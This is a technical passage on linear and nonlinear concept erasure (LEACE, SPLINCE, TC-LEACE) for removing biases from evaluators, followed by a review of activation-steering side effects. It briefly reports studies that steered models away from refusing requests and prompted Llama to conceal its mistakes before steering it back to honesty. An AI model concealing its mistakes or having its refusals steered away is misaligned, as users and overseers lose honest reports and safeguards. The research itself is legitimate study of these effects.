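As the previous section explained, linear erasure has to remove the covariance between the hidden state h and the cue. The law of total covariance splits this into the average covariance within each quality level and the covariance between the averages of the levels:

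Cov(h, z) = (1 − q) c₀ + q c₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

Here q is the share of good answers. For bad answers (subscript 0) and good answers (subscript 1), c is the covariance between h and z, ρ is the share with the cue, and μ is the mean hidden state. The terms with c₀ and c₁ describe how the hidden state changes with the cue among equally good answers. The last term exists only because the cue is more common at one quality level than the other, and it points along μ₁ − μ₀, the direction that separates good answers from bad ones.

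For example, suppose a hidden state has two entries. The first is z, and the second is 2y plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the second measures quality imperfectly and does not respond to the cue. Half the answers are good, half have the cue, and β = 0.5. Within each quality level, the covariance is (0.1875, 0). The mean hidden states of good and bad answers differ by (0.5, 2), so the last term is 0.25 × 0.5 × (0.5, 2) = (0.0625, 0.25). The total is (0.25, 0.25). Dividing it by the variance of z, 0.25, gives a difference of means δ = (1, 1), so the estimated bias direction gives the quality entry as much weight as the cue entry.

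Here, LEACE subtracts (z − 0.5) times δ from each hidden state. This makes the first entry constant. The second entry falls by half a point if the answer has the cue and rises by half a point if it does not. A readout that used only the second entry was unbiased before the edit, but now it scores answers with the cue one point too low relative to answers without it. Orthogonal projection along δ would rank the answers the same way as LEACE.

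### Why the penalty is unavoidable

He and colleagues prove that no other linear edit or readout would have avoided this problem. Their Proposition 1 assumes that β is not zero and that the edited hidden states linearly guard the cue across the whole dataset. No linear score can then meet both of these conditions:

- the score is informative, so that good answers have a higher mean score than bad ones
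- the score is free of the cue within quality levels, so that equally good answers have the same mean score with and without it.

To prove this, suppose that a score is free of the cue within quality levels, and let g₁ and g₀ be its means for good and bad answers. The mean score of answers with the cue is g₀ + P(y = 1 | z = 1)(g₁ − g₀), and replacing z = 1 with z = 0 gives the mean for answers without it. The two means differ by β(g₁ − g₀). Linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero, and since β is not zero, g₁ must equal g₀. On average, the score then separates good answers from bad ones no better than a constant would.

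A linear score that remains informative about quality must therefore differ between equally good answers with and without the cue. If good and bad answers are d points apart both with and without the cue, guardedness requires an offset of −βd for answers with the cue. In the example, this is −0.5 × 2 = −1, the penalty that LEACE produced. If the cue were more common among bad answers, β would be negative and answers with the cue would get a bonus.

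Even a successful erasure can leave the cue detectable among equally good answers. On face photographs, He and colleagues used a linear classifier to predict the erased attribute from the task label and LEACE-edited embeddings. For one image model, the classifier ranked a picture with the attribute above a same-label picture without it 58% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. For the most strongly associated attributes, the figure was 62%.

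The same conflict arises if an edit makes the hidden states fully independent of the cue, so that nonlinear readers cannot find it either. The second part of Proposition 1 covers this case, and Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove it in the setting of fairness between two groups of people. They also show how much a partial erasure can keep. For an evaluator that accepts or rejects answers, their bound is

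|TPR − FPR| ≤ (ε + ρ) / |β|,

where TPR and FPR are the shares of good and bad answers it accepts, among answers with the cue or among those without it. ε is the gap in acceptance rates between answers with and without the cue, and ρ (unrelated to ρ₀ and ρ₁ above) is the largest such gap within a quality level. With β = 0.5, an evaluator that accepts 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones must allow gaps that sum to at least 0.3. With β = 0.05, 0.03 could be enough. A weak association therefore makes a nearly complete erasure affordable.

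### The cost in correct rankings

Corollary 1 turns the offset into lost accuracy. It measures accuracy by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen good answer scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. It assumes that scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread in all four combinations of cue and quality. Let Δ be the distance between the mean scores of good and bad answers, in standard deviations, and suppose that it is the same with and without the cue. If β is positive, the chances of a correct ranking after the edit are

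- Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2) if only the good answer has the cue
- Φ((1 + β)Δ/√2) if only the bad answer has it
- Φ(Δ/√2) if both or neither have it,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The running example has Δ = 2 and β = 0.5. Because the groups are balanced, 75% of good answers and 25% of bad ones have the cue, and these shares determine how common each kind of pair is.

| Pair | Share of pairs | Correct before | Correct after |
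|---|---|---|---|
| Only the good answer has the cue | 56% | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Only the bad answer has the cue | 6% | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Both or neither have it | 38% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| All pairs | 100% | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The loss comes from pairs where the cue and quality agree. Results improve on pairs where they disagree, but there are only a ninth as many of these. A test set with only long bad answers and short good ones would show an improvement from 0.92 to 0.98.

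The table starts from an unbiased readout. A readout that instead adds the first entry gives every answer with the cue a one-point bonus. Its overall accuracy before the edit is 0.95, higher than that of the unbiased readout, because the cue is informative in this dataset and the quality entry is noisy. After the edit, its accuracy also falls to 0.83. Removing only the bonus would have lowered accuracy by about 0.02. The other 0.09 of the drop comes from the penalty that global erasure adds.

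### A test on 85 pairs of attributes

He and colleagues tested the prediction on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs labeled with attributes such as "smiling" or "wearing earrings". For each test, they chose one attribute to predict and another to erase. They fixed 100 such pairs of attributes in advance and kept the 85 that had enough pictures of every combination. The association between the two attributes ranged from almost zero to 0.68, for smiling and high cheekbones. They computed embeddings with four image models, applied LEACE and trained a new linear classifier to predict the first attribute. Then they measured how much of the accuracy loss fell on pairs of pictures that differed in the erased attribute.

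The prediction, which used only measurements made before erasure, explained 92 to 96% of the variation in this loss across the 85 pairs (measured by R²), depending on the image model. A regression on |β| alone explained 41 to 53%, so the separation Δ and the mix of pairs also matter. When the researchers used separations measured after the edit, the prediction explained 97 to 99%.

Most of the losses were small because most of the associations were weak. The average loss on these pairs of pictures was 0.011 to 0.014. It rose to between 0.031 and 0.039 for the third of attribute pairs with the strongest associations, where |β| averaged 0.23. The prediction was typically off by about 0.003, roughly a quarter of the average loss. That is accurate enough to distinguish erasures that cause larger losses from those that cause small ones, but not to compare two erasures that both cause small losses.

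The corollary also leaves out some of the damage because it assumes that the edit does not affect pairs of pictures that match in the erased attribute. These pairs accounted for about a fifth to a quarter of the total loss. With little data, the prediction can instead overestimate the loss. It did so by 0.017 to 0.029 in simulations with about 31 examples per dimension, and by similar amounts on chest X-rays. An eraser fitted to so few examples does not fully hide the cue in new data, so the offset is smaller than the theory requires.

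### Why nonlinear readers lose less

A small neural network trained on the same edited embeddings had an average loss of 0.0006 to 0.0017 on pairs that differed in the erased attribute, about a tenth of the linear classifier's loss. The neural network could use the group differences that linear erasure leaves in place.

We can show how this restores accuracy by adding a third entry to the hidden state in the running example. Like the one in the previous section, it is −2 or 2 for answers with the cue and 0 for all others. LEACE does not change this entry. A reader that adds a quarter of the entry's square to the score restores the point that the edit removed, and accuracy returns to 0.92.

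The same reader could restore the one-point bonus by adding half of the square. Nonlinear readers keep their accuracy because they can still detect the cue after the edit, so they can also keep the bias. In the CelebA experiment, neural networks given the task label could still recover the erased attribute from the edited embeddings almost as well as from the originals.

### The limit on perfect erasure

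Suppose that an eraser could hide the cue from every possible reader. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives a ceiling on how much of the original hidden state h such an eraser can keep. If the edited state h′ is statistically independent of z, then

I(h′; h) ≤ H(h | z).

The left side is the mutual information, the number of bits h′ preserves about h. The right side is the uncertainty that remains about h when z is known. The eraser uses only h, so z gives no information about h′ beyond what h gives. Therefore I(h′; h) = I(h′; z) + I(h′; h | z). Perfect erasure makes I(h′; z) zero, and I(h′; h | z) cannot exceed H(h | z), which gives the bound. The result assumes a finite number of possible hidden states.

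For a cue with two values, the ceiling on the information an eraser can keep is at most one bit below the information in the original state. An eraser can reach this ceiling and still remove all the information about quality, because the ceiling counts all information about the hidden state equally. Suppose that a hidden state records only whether an answer is long and whether it is correct. Half the answers are long, and 75% of the long ones and 25% of the short ones are correct. One eraser maps "long and correct" and "short and wrong" to a value A, and the other two states to a value B. Long and short answers both have a 75% chance of being mapped to A, so the erased state contains no information about length. The eraser keeps 0.81 bits, which is exactly the ceiling. But half the answers at A are correct, and so are half of those at B, so the erased state contains no information about quality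 either. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* gives a construction for groups whose distributions match up to relabelling, and it produces this eraser.

Other erasers would keep some information about quality, within limits that depend on β. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proved a lower bound on the combined error of two groups. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) states a consequence of such a bound, that after full erasure the error rate in at least one group is at least half the gap in base rates, which here is β/2. In the example, an evaluator that cannot detect length has to accept the same share r of long answers as of short ones. Since 75% of the long answers and 25% of the short ones are correct, its error rate is at least |0.75 − r| on long answers and at least |r − 0.25| on short ones. These rates add up to at least 0.5,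 so at least one of them is 25% or more. This holds even if the original hidden state identified every correct answer.

According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026), if the hidden state combines the cue with other content that is statistically independent of it, an ideal eraser can remove the cue and keep all of that content. Quality can be part of this independent content only if β = 0. In the paper's simulation, small departures from independence caused correspondingly small losses.

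Existing nonlinear erasers may fall well short of what is possible. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) erase a concept gradually to track how usefulness declines as protection improves. Simai and colleagues compared their own method with Obliviator at predicting professions from biographies while hiding gender. When gender was close to unreadable, their method kept a profession accuracy of about 74%, against 56 to 61% for the two versions of Obliviator. At least 13 points of Obliviator's loss therefore came from the method, not from a limit on erasure.

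### From image embeddings to evaluators

The covariance split and Proposition 1 hold for any vectors with two yes-or-no labels, so they apply to an evaluator's hidden states. We can only infer how large the loss would be in an evaluator. The classifiers in the CelebA experiment learned from the edited embeddings, while an evaluator's readout is usually frozen. Proposition 1 covers a frozen linear readout, but such a readout may also lose accuracy when comparing answers that match in the cue, which Corollary 1 does not account for. If the edit is in an earlier layer, the final score is no longer a linear function of the edited state. The later layers might then avoid some of the loss, as the neural networks did, but they were not trained to do so.

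Corollary 1 also compares good and bad items from the whole dataset, whereas a reward model usually compares answers to the same prompt. The reward model is therefore affected by the association between the bias and quality among answers to the same prompt, which can have the opposite sign from the association across the dataset. For example, long answers may be wrong more often across the dataset because hard questions attract them, even if the longer of two answers to the same question is usually better.

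Most importantly, β is a property of the data used to fit the eraser, and the researcher can choose that data. With contrast pairs, every answer appears once with the cue and once without it, so β = 0 and the association term is zero. In the running example, the estimated direction becomes (1, 0), and removing it leaves the quality entry intact and gives an accuracy of 0.92. After this edit, a linear probe would still predict the cue better than chance on ordinary answers, because good answers have the cue more often and the probe can identify good answers from the quality entry. A researcher who took this as a failure and kept erasing until the probe dropped to chance would bring back the one-point penalty.

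## Erasure methods that protect the grading signal

Contrast pairs remove the association between a cue and quality, but someone has to write a second version of each answer that differs only in the cue. For cues such as authorship, nobody may know how to do that. A researcher who has only existing answers can use quality labels to help separate the bias from the legitimate signal, as SPLINCE and TC-LEACE do. SPLINCE preserves the covariance between hidden states and quality, while TC-LEACE removes the cue only among answers of equal quality.

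### How SPLINCE works

Holstege and colleagues, who first circulated their method under the name SPLICE, impose two conditions on the edited hidden state h′:

Cov(h′, z) = 0 and Cov(h′, y) = Cov(h, y).

As before, z marks the cue and y marks a good answer. The first condition hides the cue from every linear predictor. The second keeps the average gap between good and bad answers unchanged for any linear readout, frozen or not. Many edits satisfy both conditions, and SPLINCE is the one that changes the hidden states least.

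When the cue and quality each have two values, we can derive the edit from the formula for LEACE. Any projection that removes only the difference of means δ has the form

h′ = h − [u · (h − μ) / (u · δ)] δ.

The vector u determines how much of δ to subtract from each hidden state. LEACE sets u to w = Σ⁻¹δ, the least-squares probe for the cue. Now let γ be the difference between the mean hidden states of good and bad answers. The second condition holds if u · γ = 0, because the amount subtracted is then the same, on average, for good and bad answers. The smallest edit that achieves this uses

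u = w − k Σ⁻¹γ,

with the number k chosen so that u · γ = 0. The result is an oblique projection, which means that it measures the hidden state along one direction and subtracts along another.

In the previous section's example, the first entry of the hidden state is the cue and the second is a noisy measure of quality, with an association of β = 0.5. There δ = (1, 1) and γ = (0.5, 2), so u is proportional to (4, −1). SPLINCE therefore subtracts

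[4(h₁ − 0.5) − (h₂ − 1)] / 3

from both entries. An answer with the cue and a quality entry of 2 moves from (1, 2) to (0.67, 1.67), while LEACE would move it to (0.5, 1.5).

Suppose a frozen readout uses only the second entry. Before any edit, it scores good answers 2 points higher than bad ones on average. LEACE narrows this gap to 1.5 points, and SPLINCE keeps it at 2. But the readout ranks the answers identically after either edit, because LEACE turns the second entry into h₂ − h₁ and SPLINCE turns it into (4/3)(h₂ − h₁), each plus a constant. The penalty for having the cue also grows by a factor of 4/3, from 1 point under LEACE to 1.33 under SPLINCE, so the readout still ranks 83% of pairs correctly. SPLINCE could not have removed the penalty, because Proposition 1 covers every edit that hides the cue across the whole dataset.

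SPLINCE has no solution if δ and γ are parallel, because any vector u perpendicular to γ is then also perpendicular to δ. This happens when an evaluator encodes quality and nothing about the cue itself. If long answers are more often better, its hidden states still differ between long and short answers, but only in quality, so a linear edit cannot remove the length difference and keep the quality difference.

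Nearly parallel directions are also a problem. If θ is the angle between δ and γ after whitening, SPLINCE's mean squared change to the hidden states is 1/sin²θ times that of LEACE. The ratio is 4 at 30 degrees and 33 at 10 degrees. Changes that large may disrupt the later layers of a frozen model.

### Why retraining can cancel the benefit

The earlier result that erasers removing the same subspace give identical predictions after unregularised retraining is Theorem 2 of Holstege and colleagues. To see why it holds, let P and R be two projections that send the same directions to zero. The vectors h and Rh differ only by something that P removes, so

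P(Rh) = Ph.

A readout that computes a · Ph from the first edit can therefore be rewritten as (Pᵀa) · Rh, which computes the same score from the second. Any readout of the second edit can likewise be rewritten for the first. The set of possible scores is the same for both edits, so training that finds the best one produces the same predictions with either.

Regularisation breaks this equivalence because it penalises large weights, and the same score can require different weights after different edits. In the two-entry example, a weight of 1 on the second entry gives h₂ − h₁ after LEACE, while weights of 0.18 and 0.71 on the two entries give it after SPLINCE. A penalty on squared weights is 1 for LEACE and 0.53 for SPLINCE, so a regularised readout can keep more of the quality signal after SPLINCE.

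SPLINCE can also change a frozen readout's rankings if the readout uses other information. Suppose the hidden state has a third entry, such as the answer's tone, which varies with a standard deviation of 1 and is independent of the cue and quality. The frozen readout adds the second and third entries. LEACE shrinks the gap between good and bad answers, which gives tone more influence over the ranking, and SPLINCE prevents this.

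| Edit | Average gap between good and bad answers | Penalty for the cue at equal quality | Correct rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 0.84 |
| LEACE | 1.5 | 1 | 0.76 |
| SPLINCE | 2 | 1.33 | 0.79 |

SPLINCE recovers some of the lost accuracy here, but it treats equally good answers less equally than LEACE does. The covariance condition also preserves anything the readout gained from the bias. If the readout had given higher scores to answers with the cue, the average gap between good and bad answers would have included part of that increase, and SPLINCE would have kept the whole gap.

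On real data, SPLINCE outperformed earlier erasers on two benchmarks of gender bias, with little damage to the main task. One was Bias in Bios, a set of biographies also used to test R-LACE and LEACE. Some professions in it are strongly associated with gender, so LEACE can be expected to remove useful information. The other was WinoBias, in which a model must work out which of two people a pronoun refers to, in sentences that either match or contradict gender stereotypes. By Theorem 2, any advantage over LEACE must come from regularised or frozen readouts, or from nonlinear layers after the edit.

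### Erasing within quality levels

TC-LEACE, from He and colleagues, gives up the goal that causes the penalty. It does not require answers with and without the cue to have the same mean hidden state overall. It requires this only among good answers and, separately, among bad ones:

Cov(h′, z | y = 0) = 0 and Cov(h′, z | y = 1) = 0.

To achieve this, the researcher computes the covariance between the hidden state and the cue within each quality level, which gives the vectors c₀ and c₁. The edit is the same as LEACE, except that it removes both vectors, after whitening, instead of the overall covariance:

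r(h) = h − W⁺Q_C W(h − μ),

where Q_C projects onto the space spanned by Wc₀ and Wc₁. It removes two directions at most, or one if the vectors are parallel. Among the linear edits that meet both conditions, TC-LEACE changes the hidden states least.

In the running example, c₀ and c₁ both equal (0.1875, 0), so the edit changes only the first entry and leaves the quality entry intact. The readout in the table keeps its original accuracy of 0.84. If an evaluator encodes quality but not the cue itself, both vectors are zero and TC-LEACE changes nothing. SPLINCE has no solution in this case.

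The price is that the cue remains readable across the whole dataset. After the edit,

Cov(h′, z) = (ρ₁ − ρ₀) Cov(h′, y),

where ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the shares of good and bad answers that have the cue. Answers with the cue still score higher on average if they are better on average. In the example, they lead by 0.5 × 2 = 1 point. A person who knew only whether each answer was good could guess the cue with an AUROC of 0.5 + |β|/2, which is 0.75 here. As with contrast pairs, a probe that still finds the cue may be detecting nothing more than quality.

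This tradeoff is acceptable for most evaluators because the remaining difference reflects quality, not scoring bias. The difference would matter to someone who needs long and short answers to receive the same average score even when one group is better.

Fitting TC-LEACE requires a quality label and a cue label for the same answers. SPLINCE uses each label's covariance with the hidden state separately, so the quality labels could come from one set of answers and the cue labels from another set drawn from the same source. Once fitted, each method applies a fixed formula to every new answer and needs no labels.

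TC-LEACE depends heavily on the quality labels being free of the bias. Suppose the labellers in the running example marked one in three of the long, bad answers as good. Among answers labelled good, the long ones are now slightly worse than the short ones, and the difference between the two groups is (1, −0.2). Among answers labelled bad, it is (1, 0). These vectors are no longer parallel, so they span the whole two-entry space. TC-LEACE removes both, which erases all the information about quality.

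With unlimited data, a much smaller labelling error would have the same effect, because the formula removes the second direction however small the difference is. With few labelled answers, sampling noise would mostly determine that direction, and the damage would probably be smaller. A researcher could also merge the two covariances into one direction. In the example, this leaves long answers with a bonus of about a tenth of a point but keeps almost all the information about quality.

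### A test on chest radiographs

He and colleagues designed TC-LEACE for hospitals that want to share image embeddings without revealing a patient's treatment. Their main test used 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, while hiding the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. Pneumothorax appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. The association was therefore 0.77, stronger than for any pair of attributes in the celebrity photographs.

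RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest radiographs, turned each image into a vector of 768 numbers. The researchers split the patients into five groups and tested on each group in turn. They fitted the eraser on part of the remaining data, applied it to all the vectors and trained a new readout to predict the diagnosis. To measure leakage, they also trained classifiers, called attackers, to detect the tube from the edited vector and the true diagnosis. They scored the attackers on how well they detected tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. The table gives AUROC values, for which 0.5 is guessing.

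| What was predicted | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, linear readout | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Diagnosis, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Diagnosis among images without a tube, linear readout | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Tube within diagnosis groups, attacker chosen on validation data | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube within diagnosis groups, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

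LEACE lowered the linear readout's accuracy by 0.176, and TC-LEACE lowered it by 0.042, about a quarter as much. Despite this gap, the two edits hid the tube about equally well within diagnosis groups. The difference was 0.004 in favor of TC-LEACE, with a 95% interval from 0.021 in its favor to 0.014 against it.

These scores show the penalty that Proposition 1 predicts. Before the edit, the linear readout detected treated cases more reliably than untreated ones, probably because it used the tube as a shortcut. Treated cases outranked images with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube about 95% of the time. After LEACE this fell to about 61%, well below the 81% for untreated cases, because the edit had made evidence of the disease count against a diagnosis. After TC-LEACE the figure was 89%, still slightly above that for untreated cases.

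TC-LEACE also beat LEACE by 0.046 on images without a tube, where the shortcut cannot help, so preserving the shortcut does not fully explain its advantage. Two other image models gave similar results. Their linear readouts lost about 0.17 after LEACE and about a quarter of that after TC-LEACE. Attackers did slightly better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE, by 0.025 and 0.023 on the two models, within the margin of 0.079 that the researchers had set in advance.

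Replacing LEACE with SPLINCE made almost no difference on the same data. The retrained linear readers' scores changed by at most 0.003, or by at most 0.009 when the researchers fitted the erasers on the vectors to be shared. This agrees with Theorem 2, because both methods remove the same single direction. The readers' light regularisation was evidently too weak to make the results differ much. The experiment did not test a frozen readout, so it doesn't show how much SPLINCE would help an evaluator that is not retrained.

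The neural networks lost little accuracy under either edit, as they did on the photographs. A nonlinear readout would therefore have recovered most of the accuracy without TC-LEACE, but with the same risk of bringing the bias back.

Post-hoc orthogonalization, a simpler method, resulted in more leakage than no edit at all. It uses the known tube label of each image and subtracts the average difference between images with and without a tube. Because tubes and the diagnosis were strongly associated in this dataset, much of that difference reflected the diagnosis. For RAD-DINO, the neural-network attacker's score within diagnosis groups rose from 0.877 to 0.944. Correcting an evaluator by subtracting the average difference between long and short answers risks the same mistake.

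### Small samples and weak associations

TC-LEACE has to estimate a direction within each quality level, and one level may contain few examples of the cue. Only 170 radiographs showed a tube without a pneumothorax, which left about 100 for fitting the eraser in 768 dimensions. Within this group, the linear attacker scored 0.651 after TC-LEACE and 0.608 after LEACE. When the researchers fitted TC-LEACE on the vectors to be shared, the score fell to 0.502, so the weakness came from too little data to estimate the direction for new patients.

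He and colleagues give a rough formula for this error. With n examples in a level, a share p of which have the cue, and d entries in the hidden state, the squared difference between the group means that remains after the edit is about

(d − 1) / (n p(1 − p)),

measured in whitened coordinates. For a hidden state with 4,096 entries and a cue in half the answers, keeping this below 1 would take about 16,000 labelled answers at each quality level.

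A frozen readout should need far fewer answers because it uses only one direction. The formula adds up the errors in all directions, and only a readout trained to find those errors can exploit the total. In a single direction, the squared error is typically only about 1/(n p(1 − p)). With 1,000 answers at a level, half of them with the cue, the squared error is 0.004, which leaves a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations.

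TC-LEACE helps little when the association is weak. On the 85 pairs of attributes in the celebrity photographs, it roughly halved the linear readout's average loss on pictures that differ in the erased attribute, to between 0.004 and 0.007. Almost all the improvement came from the third of pairs with the strongest associations, where it removed about two thirds of the loss. It made almost no difference in the middle third and did slightly worse than LEACE in the weakest third, probably because it removes two directions instead of one. Across all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The strong result on radiographs comes from one hospital's data and one pair of attributes, although it held for three image models.

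### Separating stereotypes from facts

The same attribute can be a bias in one context and a fact in another. A language model that assumes a nurse is a woman is relying on a stereotype, but one that infers this from the word "she" is using information in the text, which it may need to choose the right grammatical gender in a translation. Erasing everything the model encodes about gender would remove both the stereotype and the information it needs.

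2DAMA (2025) adjusts a language model's weights to try to remove gender stereotypes while keeping factual information about gender, which it treats as a separate signal. In reported tests, it reduced gender bias in English and in translation while preserving the factual cues. As with SPLINCE, if both signals lay along exactly the same direction, no linear edit at that point in the model could remove one and keep the other.

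Similarly, an edit can remove the effect of invented citations on an evaluator and keep the effect of real ones only if the evaluator's hidden states differ between the two.

### Choosing an eraser

The first step is to measure the association between the cue and quality on the kind of comparison the evaluator will make. For a reward model, that usually means answers to the same prompt. If |β| is below about 0.1, the results on photographs suggest that LEACE will do little damage to a linear readout and that TC-LEACE will not improve on it. With a stronger association, hiding the cue across the whole dataset does considerable damage to the grading signal, and it is better to remove the cue's effect at equal quality. Contrast pairs, when someone can write them, do this without quality labels.

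Without contrast pairs, the choice of method depends on the quality labels. TC-LEACE suits tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where the labels do not depend on anyone's taste for length or confidence. Ordinary human preference labels are riskier because they may contain the bias that the researcher wants to remove. Without trustworthy labels, neither TC-LEACE nor SPLINCE can reliably separate legitimate signal from bias, but a partial projection at least limits how much of both it removes.

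SPLINCE is worth considering when the cue must be hidden from linear predictors across the whole dataset and the readout is frozen or strongly regularised. If a linear readout will be retrained with little or no regularisation, LEACE gives the same predictions as SPLINCE and needs no quality labels.

Developers who can retrain the whole model can also apply erasure during training. Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, refitted LEACE repeatedly while they trained an image encoder, so that the encoder could learn to store useful information where the eraser would not remove it. On celebrity photographs, task accuracy was 0.863, compared with 0.607 when they applied erasure to the same type of encoder after training. On a second set of face photographs, the figures were 0.756 and 0.527.

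Their method fits a separate eraser for each task class and uses a predicted class to choose between them. An evaluator built this way would have to guess an answer's quality before removing the bias from the grade. If the bias influenced that guess, a padded wrong answer could receive the edit meant for good answers. TC-LEACE avoids this problem because it applies the same edit to every answer.

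## Side effects on the rest of a frozen model

An edit can lower a frozen evaluator's accuracy even if the bias direction carries no legitimate signal. The later layers were trained on unedited hidden states, so their training didn't determine how they respond when an edit produces states unlike those. The bias direction also overlaps with the directions of other concepts, so removing it changes those concepts slightly. A model relies on some directions far more than others, so two edits of the same size can do very different amounts of damage.

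Most of the evidence on these side effects comes from steering, but erasure also leaves the later layers with changed states to work with.

### Measuring the cost of a direction

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, propose a way to estimate this damage and to find the least disruptive edit that achieves a set effect. Their method is called COAST. Suppose that an edit moves a hidden state from h to x. For any other concept with direction f, the amount of that concept changes by f · (x − h). Squaring this change and averaging over all concepts gives

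E[(f · (x − h))²] = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h), with Σ = E[f fᵀ].

Nobody has a full list of the concepts in a model, so COAST replaces this Σ with the second moments of the hidden states, E[h hᵀ], which a researcher can estimate by running ordinary text through the model. A hidden state is roughly a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by how active the concept is. Concepts that are often or strongly active therefore count for more. COAST then solves

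minimise (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h) subject to |x| = 1 and d · x = α.

Here d is the steering direction, and α sets how much of it the edited state should contain. All three vectors have length 1, and the method restores the hidden state's original length afterwards.

The two-entry example with a covariance of 0.5 shows what Σ does, if we ignore the condition on length. Lowering the first entry by 1 and leaving the second alone scores 1 on COAST's measure. Also raising the second entry by 0.5 reduces the score to 0.75, the minimum, because it partly cancels the effect on concepts that push both entries up together. However, this edit produces a more unusual hidden state, since it moves the entries in opposite directions and they usually rise and fall together. Such states were rare in training, so later layers may handle them badly, and COAST's measure does not include that risk.

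On Qwen2.5-14B, higher measured damage correlated strongly with lower accuracy on each of six benchmarks (r below −0.9). However, each data point was one steering method at one strength, and stronger steering both raises the damage and lowers accuracy. The correlation therefore does not show that the measure can be used to pick the safer of two equally strong edits.

Comparing COAST with Slerp is more informative. Slerp rotates the hidden state straight towards d, as COAST would if it weighted every direction equally. Nguyen and colleagues steered four models away from refusing requests and measured their accuracy on unrelated tasks. When the steering was equally effective, COAST was up to 20% more accurate than plain addition, but its average accuracy was within 0.4 points of Slerp's on all four models and slightly lower on two. The researchers suggest that COAST's step-by-step search sometimes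 overshoots where Slerp has an exact solution. Most of the gain over addition therefore seems to come from keeping the hidden state's length fixed rather than from weighting the directions.

The weighting would not change LEACE, which is optimal under any inner product.

### Losses on general benchmarks

The damage also depends on which tokens an edit touches. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, gave Llama-3.3-70B system prompts that told it to conceal its mistakes or to be dismissive, then tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering. The simplest method added the same vector to every token. Two selective methods acted only on tokens whose component along the direction, ρ = v · h, was below a threshold m that separates honest from dishonest responses (or compassionate from dismissive ones).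 Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) moves every such token to a fixed target s:

h′ = h + (s − ρ) v.

Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) moves it in proportion to its distance from the threshold:

h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ) v.

The table gives an LLM judge's scores for honesty and compassion, each out of 100, and the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

| Method | Honesty | MMLU with honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU with compassion steering |
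|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2 | 25 | 82.2 |
| Same vector for every token | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
| StTP | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
| StMP | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

StTP lowered MMLU scores by 16 points when it steered towards honesty but by only 4 when it steered towards compassion. Herbster and colleagues attribute the difference to neutral tokens. In Llama, the tokens of an ordinary exam question fall below the honesty threshold even though they aren't dishonest, so StTP steers them. It also moves them far, because the target for honesty was 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest response.

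StMP's results fit this account. It acts on the same tokens as StTP but hardly moves those near the threshold. With a threshold of 0 and a target of 5, StTP would move a token at −0.1 by 5.1, while StMP with α = 4, the strength used for honesty, would move it by 0.8. Part of StMP's advantage may reflect weaker steering, since it restored less honesty. The loss also depends on the model, since StTP steered Qwen3.6-27B towards honesty without reducing its general ability.

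Only the selective methods of compassion steering were largely harmless. Adding the same vector everywhere lowered scores by about 7 points, and at high strengths MMLU accuracy fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from random guessing.

A bias edit runs a similar risk if it treats ordinary hidden states as biased. Orthogonal projection can do this unless it is centred on the average hidden state, as LEACE is.

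### Forecasting side effects

Before editing a model, it would help to know which abilities the edit will affect. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how common side effects are. They steered about 50 behaviors, one at a time, in three small open models and had an LLM judge score the resulting text from 1 to 4 on each of 67 behaviors. Between 33 and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviors showed a significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects came from the particular directions rather than from steering in general.

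One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. Steering tended to make the text either more elaborate in many ways at once or terser. An edit against length bias might therefore have wider side effects than one against a narrower cue, though these experiments tested how models write, not how they grade.

The cosine similarity between two steering directions, which is their dot product when both have length 1, predicts side effects poorly. It explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several variants explained 23%. One reason is that similarity is symmetric and side effects are not. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. When both effects in a pair were significant, they had opposite signs in 18 to 26% of cases. Low similarity also does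 not guarantee small side effects, since a direction's similarity to the refusal direction did not predict how much it would affect refusals.

Ong and colleagues made a better forecast by estimating what the later layers do to the steering vector. They used only unsteered text, from which they fitted a linear map W that predicts the hidden state four or five layers after the edit from the state at the edited layer. They also trained a probe rⱼ to detect each behavior j at the later layer. The forecast effect of steering behavior i on behavior j is

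rⱼ · (W vᵢ).

The predicted effect of steering behavior i on behavior j can differ from the predicted effect of steering j on i, because the forecast uses the steering vector of the steered behavior and the probe of the affected one.

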